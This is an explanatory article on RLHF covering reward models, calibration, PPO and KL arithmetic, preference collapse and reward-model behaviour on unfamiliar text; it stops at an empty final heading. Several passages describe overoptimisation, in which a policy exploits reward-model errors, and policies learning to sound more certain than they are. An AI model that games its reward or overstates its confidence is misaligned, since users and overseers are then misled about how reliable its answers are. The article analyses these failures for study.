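# RLHF, learned reward models and overconfidence outside the training distribution

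## The RLHF pipeline, calibration and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where a good result is hard to specify but easy to recognise. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply to a worried student, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to develop a way of scoring replies numerically, then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

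In RLHF, a language model's answers are scored by a second neural network, the reward model, which learned to score from a limited set of comparisons. The language model soon writes answers unlike any in that set. This is why people often claim that RLHF makes models overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The claim may be right, but it combines several statements about two different networks, and each statement needs its own evidence.

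### Three stages of training

The standard RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgements. They called the resulting model InstructGPT, and it was a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. The fine-tuned model is already a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. A frozen copy later serves as the reference policy.

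The second stage produces the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and every pair within a ranking counts as one comparison. The model is trained to score the response people preferred in each pair higher than the other.

No human scores the answers in the third stage. The policy answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

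A real comparison shows what each stage of the pipeline passes to the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes it from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One response was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second response, which was also correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

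Put that prompt through the pipeline, with invented numbers. After supervised fine-tuning the policy names Ramaphosa in 60% of its responses and Zuma in 40%. A labeller picks the Ramaphosa answer, and the reward model, trained on this pair and many others, comes to score it 1.4 and the Zuma answer −0.8. Only the gap of 2.2 carries meaning, since comparisons contain no information about the absolute level. During reinforcement learning the policy samples both answers many times, and PPO makes the higher-scoring one more likely, until the policy names Ramaphosa 95% of the time. (In PRISM the two answers came from two different models. In an RLHF run both would normally come from the model in training.)

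The comparison records that the second answer won, but not why. That answer was correct, but it was also longer, politer and more hedged, so a reward model could fit this label by rewarding any of those features. Other comparisons are needed to distinguish between them.

RLHF is also no longer used alone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Some recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, go through a further step that merges several specialised models into one. If a finished chatbot is overconfident, RLHF is therefore one of several possible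 causes, and the useful measurements are those taken just before and just after the preference stage.

### Calibration

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, similarly call a neural network perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

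The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 50%, of which five are right. It is overconfident by 0.3 in the first bin and calibrated in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

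ECE uses the absolute value of the error, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can both score 0.15. The score also depends on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can reduce its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. In the example, the model would report 55% for all twenty answers, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answer to trust. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The twenty answers above, with their original confidences, have an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

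The same arithmetic works for a reward model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, treat the two responses in a comparison as two classes and convert the score gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the gap of 2.2 in the example gives 90%. The reward model is calibrated at that gap if people prefer the higher-scoring response in nine out of ten such pairs.

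Few developers publish calibration scores for their policy models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores.

### What counts as a policy's confidence

For a policy, ECE needs a confidence to start from, and there are at least three candidates.

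One measure of confidence is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, but the product becomes tiny for long responses, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. This score still depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. Across twenty pairings of model and question set, the same answers looked underconfident in eighteen when scored after the bare question and overconfident in all twenty when scored after the original prompt. A report that a model's token probabilities are overconfident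 therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt used for scoring.

Another problem is that different wordings of the same answer, such as "Ramaphosa" and "Cyril Ramaphosa", split its probability between them. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several responses, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the probability spreads across the groups.

Verbalised confidence is what a model states when asked how sure it is, and it barely follows the token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the token probabilities. For individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135. One reason is that the ratings bunch near the top of the scale, so sound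 and shaky answers get the same number.

A model also conveys confidence through tone, which is what most readers have to rely on. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term linguistic assertiveness for the modal verbs, adverbs and other cues that make a statement sound firm or doubtful, regardless of the underlying probabilities. The scoring instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) range from 0 for hesitant, non-committal language to 1 for language that leaves no room for doubt. Because this score is not a probability of being right, someone has to decide how firm a sentence with a 70% chance of being right should sound before calling it too firm.

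The probability a policy assigns to an answer, the confidence it reports when asked, and the certainty its wording conveys can all differ. For example, a policy might assign "Jacob Zuma" a probability of 0.4, give its confidence as 8 out of 10 when asked, and have stated the name as fact without hedging.

### New prompts and new responses

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Inputs far from the training data are out of distribution. A policy's input is a prompt, but a reward model's input is a prompt and a response together, and either can be unfamiliar. For example, a question about Uruguayan tax law may be new to a reward model whose training comparisons included nothing about tax. Or the prompt may be a familiar question about South Africa's president, while the response is a briefing with twelve headings, a format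 no labeller saw. LeVine and colleagues tested the two cases separately by translating English prompts or English responses into other languages, and the reward model lost more accuracy when the responses changed.

Unfamiliar prompts come mostly from users after release, but RLHF itself produces unfamiliar responses during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how this happens in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When reinforcement learning begins, the policy is the supervised model, and its responses are the same kind that labellers compared. Each update then changes the policy slightly while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model scores responses that are less and less like its training data.

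Collecting more comparisons of the supervised model's responses does not solve this problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited data of this kind, training finds the reward model that best fits those responses, which is generally not the one that best fits the responses the policy writes later, unless the network can reproduce human judgement exactly. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a curve, extra points on that stretch determine the line more precisely but do not make it more accurate further along.

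Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses would help, and Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the second and third stages this way. But doing so is slow and expensive, and most of their comparisons still came from supervised models.

### Missing evidence and disagreeing people

A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons that call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. If annotators never compared responses like the one being scored, many different scores would be consistent with the training data. Label noise comes from the annotators, who misread, get tired, and want different things. Liu and colleagues stress that some of this noise is not random, because annotators differ in expertise and values, and an even split may consist of two groups with clear but opposing preferences. Collecting more comparisons reduces epistemic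 uncertainty but does not resolve real disagreement between annotators.

InstructGPT's figures illustrate how hard it is to distinguish labeller disagreement from reward model error. Its labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Whether 72.4% is good depends on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. If 45% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, no model could do much better than 72.6%, and this one would have almost no room to improve. If every pair instead divided people about 84 to 16, the overall agreement rate would be much the same, but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right 84% of the time, well above the actual model's accuracy. Only repeated labels on the same pairs could show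 which case is closer to the truth.

A single score further blurs the distinction between divided preferences and a lack of evidence. Two responses may get equal scores because a thousand people split evenly over them, or because the reward model has no basis for ranking them. An unfamiliar response may just as easily get a very high score because the model extrapolates from features that went with good answers in the training data, and the score doesn't show that it is a guess.

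### Three meanings of "overconfident"

People who call RLHF overconfident may mean that the reward model assigns too much confidence to its scores, that the policy strongly favors responses the reward model overrates, or that the policy's own confidence, on one of the three readings, exceeds its accuracy. Any of these can occur without the other two, as some invented cases show.

A reward model is badly overconfident if its score gaps imply 95% confidence on pairs where it is right 75% of the time. But if all its mistakes are among mediocre answers, and the response it ranks first is always the one people like best, a policy trained against it consistently produces good responses and may continue to state confidence that matches its accuracy.

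Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers padded with historical background. The score gaps imply 55% confidence that people will prefer the padded answer, and across all such pairs they do so 55% of the time, so the reward model is calibrated. On plain factual questions, however, people want the short answer. PPO optimises the scores, and with a light KL penalty, a small edge is enough to make the policy pad nearly every response, including those where padding does harm. The facts in its responses are no less accurate than before, and claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

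In the last case there is no reward model yet. Contractors write demonstrations that all sound certain, and the supervised model learns to output "I am 95% sure" when only 60% of its answers are right. The model is therefore overconfident before reinforcement learning begins, and a lab that measured calibration only at the end of training might well blame RLHF.

### The claim as four premises

Spelled out, the argument that RLHF breeds overconfidence away from the training data rests on four premises.

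1. *Reward models err on unfamiliar responses without signalling it.* An error that came with a warning would do less damage, because training could discount the score. An ordinary reward model returns one number and has nowhere to put a warning.

2. *Optimisation moves the policy towards those errors.* A reward model may be accurate on average and still fail here, since PPO seeks out high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states the first two premises together: the policy can move into out-of-distribution regions where scores are high and the responses are no better. This is one route to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while real quality falls.

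3. *Optimisation concentrates probability more than the evidence warrants.* The South African example went from 60% to 95% on one answer. That is justified if answers the policy gives at 95% are right about 95% of the time, and unjustified if they are right as often as before.

4. *Reward models pay for confident wording.* *The Polite Liar* (2025) puts the usual case: raters mark down responses that admit uncertainty, the reward model absorbs the habit, and the policy learns to assert. This is an argument about incentives, without a measurement behind it, and some details sit badly with it. The PRISM user chose the hedged answer over the blunt one, though the hedged one was also correct. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

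The first two premises have at least one counterexample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge whose reward was a calibrated probability that the answer was correct, and checked 25,600 of the policy's samples per run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This was an easy case, because training was short and the questions had checkable answers. But it shows that a reward can avoid overestimating accuracy while the policy changes, so the first two premises describe a risk that depends on the reward model and the length of training.

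The premises also support different conclusions. If only the first two hold, RLHF produces bad answers, but the policy may still be suitably unsure of them. RLHF produces overconfidence on familiar and strange prompts alike if only the last two hold, and distribution shift has little to do with it. The popular version of the claim needs a link between the two pairs, that is, the policy's confidence must exceed its accuracy by more where the reward model is outside its training distribution.

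## How PPO turns reward scores into a sharper policy

The third premise, that optimisation concentrates probability more than the evidence warrants, follows partly from arithmetic. The objective that PPO maximises in RLHF has an exact solution, which can put 99% of the probability on an answer that only 62% of people would prefer, according to the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to a single score

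Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of this loss over all comparisons:

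loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A gap of 2.2 in favour of the response the labeller chose gives a loss of 0.1. No gap gives a loss of 0.7, and a gap of 2.2 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.3. If people choose A over B 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.5 in favour of A, because σ(0.5) is 0.62.

Most pairs of responses get only one label, and for a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. Only the other comparisons, which the same network has to fit, limit the gap, and that limit can be weak. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for each prompt together instead.

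The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score, as Lambert describes. Only the differences between scores matter, so Ouyang and colleagues could add a constant to theirs to make the labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

The reward score has no error bar, and the preference labels used to train the reward model also lose information. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference enter the loss as the same hard label.

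### One PPO step

In the earlier South African question, the supervised policy names Ramaphosa with probability 0.6 and Zuma, the wrong answer, with probability 0.4. This time, we assume the reward model has learned to favor blunt answers and scores Zuma 1.0 and Ramaphosa 0.5. We also treat each name as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. A PPO step then runs as follows.

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI summarisation system, uses batches of 512 and about a million responses in all.

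2. The reward model reads each finished response and returns its score.

3. The software subtracts the KL penalty, which for each token is β × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability). At the start the two policies are identical and the penalty is zero. If the policy later gives Zuma 0.8, twice the reference probability, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.07 and the reward drops from 1.0 to 0.93. A token that has become less likely than under the reference policy earns a small bonus instead.

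4. A second network, the value network, predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage is the amount by which the result beats the prediction. Here the average reward is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so with a good prediction Zuma has an advantage of +0.3 and Ramaphosa one of −0.2. In longer responses, each token gets its own advantage from the way the prediction changes along the text. Ouyang and colleagues started their value network as a copy of the reward model.

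5. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others. For each token it computes the ratio of the new probability to the one recorded in step 1. It then maximises the smaller of two products: ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage, where clipping usually confines the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. After a few passes over the batch, the process starts again with fresh responses.

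In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping so that a policy could train on the same batch several times without being wrecked. They tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping set at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

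Clipping limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability within one batch. In the example, the Zuma samples stop raising Zuma's probability once it reaches 0.48, which is 1.2 times 0.4. The Ramaphosa samples keep lowering Ramaphosa's probability until it falls to 0.48, so the incentive ends with Zuma at 0.52. Zuma's probability can still rise further because all tokens share the same network weights, so an update driven by other tokens can increase it.

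The next batch starts from the new probabilities. Without the KL penalty, the incentive to raise the probability further would disappear at 52% after the first batch, 62% after the second, 75% after the third and 90% after the fourth. Learning rates in practice are far too small for such jumps, but small changes can add up over the nearly 2,000 batches of 512 in a million responses. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not its total distance from the starting policy, which only the KL penalty takes into account.

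### The policy that training aims for

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the same responses. Putting everything under one average and taking out −β gives

objective = −β × average of log [π(y) ÷ (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

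The expression in round brackets is always positive, so it would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum over all responses Z and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective then becomes −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β × log Z. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same proof. The result is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory, and notes that language-model researchers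 largely rediscovered it.

With two answers Z cancels, and the formula is easiest to use as odds:

odds under π\* = odds under π_ref × exp(score gap ÷ β)

In the example the reference odds of Zuma against Ramaphosa are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 and the score gap is 0.5.

| β | Score gap ÷ β | Odds of the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 52% |
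| 0.1 | 5 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 14,700 | 99.99% |

The reward model's scores are the same in every row, and so are the comparisons behind them.

### Ten witnesses where there was one

The optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the weight of the evidence. At β = 1, the score gap multiplies the odds by 1.65, as one witness who favours Zuma at 62 to 38 would justify. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.65¹⁰, or about 150, as if ten independent witnesses had agreed.

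Whether sharpening is a mistake depends on how often the reward model ranks answers correctly. Suppose a hundred questions look like this one, each with a score gap of 0.5, and the higher-scoring answer is correct on 62 of them. At β = 0.1, the policy gives that answer a probability of about 99% each time, but the answer is right only 62% of the time, so the policy is overconfident by 37 percentage points. If the higher-scoring answer were correct on 99 of the hundred, the same policy would be well calibrated. The formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, so the policy is equally confident in both cases.

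The scale of the scores matters as much as β does, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In principle, the Bradley-Terry loss fixes the scale, because the gap between two responses' scores has to match the log odds that people choose one over the other. If a reward model's gaps are too large, dividing them by a small β magnifies the error.

Published values of β are mostly small. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses 0.05, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports 0.001. These values are only roughly comparable because reward models use different score scales.

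### Preference collapse

Slocum and colleagues derive the same amplification for cases where raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference policy is equally likely to give either, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. They expect token probabilities to be badly calibrated because the policy ends up assigning high probability to almost everything it writes.

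Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for something slightly different. The collapse they describe comes from the reference policy and occurs even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model. Suppose the reference policy favours one answer by 99 to 1, while 70% of people prefer the other. The optimal policy still gives the less popular answer 98% of the time. Such imbalances are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, one response was usually far more probable than the other, probably because every extra token makes a response less likely.

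Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability, so that the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences. In its pure form, this ruined a small model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure that is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. This happened because almost all possible strings are gibberish, and the reward model scores gibberish unreliably. A version that still penalized departures from the reference policy for improbable responses avoided the problem. Matching preferences also suits opinions better than facts, since a policy shouldn't answer "Zuma" 62% of the time just because 62% of people prefer that answer.

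Researchers disagree about which part of the objective sharpens the policy. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula supports the second account, since removing the penalty would make the policy even sharper. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a single coefficient controls both how much the penalty spreads probability out and how strongly it pulls the policy towards the reference. A developer who lowers the coefficient to let the policy move further from the reference therefore also makes it sharper.

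*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy could produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the guaranteed probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the example at β = 0.01, Ramaphosa keeps a probability of about 3 in 10²², so no user would ever see the name.

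### When a single temperature can undo the sharpening

Sampling at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 sharpen a distribution and those above 1 flatten it. In one special case, RLHF is equivalent to changing the sampling temperature.

Suppose the reward is proportional to the log-probability under the reference policy, so that r(y) = c × log π_ref(y) for some positive c. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power c/β, and the optimum is

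π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

This is the reference policy at temperature 1 ÷ (1 + c/β). Sampling the trained policy at temperature 1 + c/β recovers the reference policy exactly, along with any calibration it had. With c and β both at 0.1, training raises a 60% probability on Ramaphosa to 69%, and sampling at a temperature of 2 returns it to 60%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) proves more generally that adding the reference log-probability to any reward amounts to changing the temperature of the reference policy.

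The special case is fairly realistic, because good answers are often those to which a well-trained model already assigns high probability. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common view that post-training does little more than temper the base model. However, the derivation applies to whole responses, while software applies temperature token by token. The two are the same for a multiple-choice letter but differ for longer text. Slocum and colleagues show a story about a doctor that turned into non-words at a token temperature of 1.4.

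Temperature scaling can't restore the reference policy's probabilities when rewards have changed the order of the answers, because a positive temperature never changes that order. In the Zuma example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the wrong answer's probability from 99% to 91%, and a temperature of 100 lowers it to 51%. No positive temperature returns it to the reference policy's 40%.

Real training does change how answers rank by probability. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) looked at reasoning problems where a model's most frequent answer before training was wrong but the right answer sometimes appeared. Lowering the temperature would have made the wrong answer more frequent, but reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised accuracy without that effect.

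A temperature can still lower average confidence to match average accuracy, even if it does not restore the reference policy, but it applies the same adjustment to every question. Suppose the higher-scoring answer is right on 90% of familiar questions and 62% of unfamiliar ones, with the same score gaps in both groups. After training at β = 0.1, the policy is about 99% confident on both. A temperature chosen on the familiar questions lowers that to about 90% on both, which is correct for the familiar group but 28 points too high for the unfamiliar one. A reward model can therefore produce the link between overconfidence and distribution shift that the popular claim needs if its score gaps stay wide on unfamiliar material while its rankings get worse.

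### What a finite run does differently

PPO would reach π\* only with unlimited steps and samples and a network flexible enough to represent any distribution. Actual runs stop short of it, and very far short when β is small. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) ran PPO at β = 0.001 for about 420 updates. At that β, the optimum would multiply the odds in the Zuma example by exp(500), which no run approaches. The policy's sharpness then depends on the learning rate and on when the developers stop training, which are as unrelated to the evidence as β is. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias they describe but leaves the target just as biased.

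Training can also produce a policy sharper than the optimal one, π\*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two answers earn equal rewards, π\* keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. But training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that methods that learn this way reinforce the first high-scoring solution they find and then stop exploring others.

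Engineers track this sharpening through entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes such falls mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which PPO makes more likely, but finds that performance can improve without entropy falling.

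Software faults cause some of the collapse in entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports a training run on Qwen3-8B in which entropy collapsed, then rose once the researchers fixed the numerical precision. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence about the objective unless someone has ruled out such faults.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and verifiable rewards in 2026

The leading labs no longer publish full recipes, as Lambert notes, so outsiders can't tell how many commercial models are still trained with PPO. Researchers still use it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026) uses the classic version with a learned reward model, and *WARC-Bench* (2025) uses PPO with program-checked rewards to train models of 7 and 72 billion parameters to operate websites.

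The main alternative to PPO is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score in place of the value network. Learned reward models are also still used alongside verifiable rewards. In the recipe for DeepSeek R1, which Lambert treats as a template for later reasoning systems, the main reinforcement learning stage consists mostly of problems whose answers a program can check, and preference reward models return in the last stage.

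GRPO can pursue the same KL-regularised objective, but it usually changes the scale of the scores. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group. If four of ten responses to the South African question name Zuma and score 1.0, and the other six name Ramaphosa and score 0.5, the advantages after division are +1.22 and −0.82. They would be the same if the Zuma responses scored only 0.55, which implies a 51% preference. The size of the gap, which is the only indication of uncertainty in the reward model's output, therefore has no effect on the update, and a barely detectable preference changes the policy as much as a clear one.

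DPO trains the policy directly towards the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives the reward as β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. To express a 62% preference at β = 0.1, the policy has to shift its log odds by 5, as in the Zuma example. DPO needs no value network, clipping or sampling, and no reward model to score unfamiliar responses during training, although the policy can still generalise badly from its fixed set of pairs.

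With verifiable rewards, a program typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which removes most of the errors covered by the first two premises. Training still sharpens the policy, and at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by about 22,000. That confidence is justified on the training problems, because the answers the policy favours are correct. Some runs, including those in *Steepest Paths First*, drop the KL penalty, and then nothing in the objective stops the policy from becoming certain.

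## How reward models judge responses unlike their training data

The first premise is that reward models make errors on unfamiliar responses without indicating uncertainty. An ordinary reward model indicates uncertainty only through a narrow gap between the scores of two responses. On unfamiliar text, a well-calibrated reward model would rank responses less accurately but also score them closer together. The premise is true to the extent that rankings get worse while the gaps stay wide.

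### Translated and scrambled summaries

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues published an early test of how a reward model judges text unlike its training data. Their reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and was far smaller than most current ones. Its training data included people's comparisons of English summaries. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged the results over the three languages.

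| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points and worsened its calibration. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and slightly improved calibration. LeVine and colleagues attribute the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) to overconfidence. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE. Translating the responses would then have lowered average confidence by only about one point, from 86.8% to 85.7%, much less than the drop in accuracy.

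The reward model was already poorly calibrated before translation. Its ECE was 14.5% on familiar text and 20.0% on translated responses, so most of the miscalibration was not due to distribution shift. Translation software may also blur the difference between a good summary and a bad one, in which case some of the lost accuracy comes from the text and not from the reward model.

The researchers varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random, with increasing probability. Light scrambling reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so overconfidence grew. Translated responses gave results similar to those with about 15% of words altered. With heavier scrambling, confidence dropped too, and calibration eventually became better than on unaltered text.

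Unfamiliar prompts barely affected the model's calibration, and its overconfidence was worst just outside the training data, among responses that still resembled ordinary summaries. A policy reaches that region first because PPO changes it in small steps. The claim that reward models are overconfident out of distribution is therefore only partly right, even for this one model.

Good calibration far from the training data is weak evidence that a reward model will be reliable during RLHF. LeVine and colleagues note that the original preference may no longer hold once most words are random. If neither of two scrambled summaries is better, the label is effectively random, and any reward model that assigns 50% confidence is calibrated. Random scrambling also differs from RLHF because PPO favours responses with high scores. A reward model can be calibrated on gibberish overall and still badly overrate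 a few strings of it.

The same problem affects the warning signal that LeVine and colleagues tried, called the energy score:

energy = −log [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Energy is high when the reward model gives both responses low scores, on the assumption that familiar text gets higher scores. It distinguished pairs of translated responses from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.63. But it misses the errors that matter most in RLHF, because an unfamiliar response that the reward model overrates has a high score and therefore low energy, like a familiar one. Ensembles and other later methods estimate uncertainty without relying on the score alone.

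### New questions and new writers

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested newer reward models on a more natural kind of shift. They trained the reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses by 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, responses by four other language models, or both. ArmoRM, a strong reward model, supplied every preference in place of people.

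For most of the tests, Hong and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.587 therefore means agreement on 79% of pairs. Converted this way, the results for ordinary Bradley-Terry training are:

| Reward model | Familiar prompts and writers | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
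| Llama-3.2 1B | 81% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 85% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85% | 85% | 80% | 79% |

New prompts made almost no difference, but responses from new models lowered performance by four to six points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new pairs were harder to rank. The 17 original models ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, whereas the four new ones were all fairly small chat models, whose responses were probably closer in quality. Still, the pattern matches the translation results. Reward models seem to be affected less by unusual prompts than by changes in how responses are written, and RLHF causes such changes.

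### Why score gaps grow too wide

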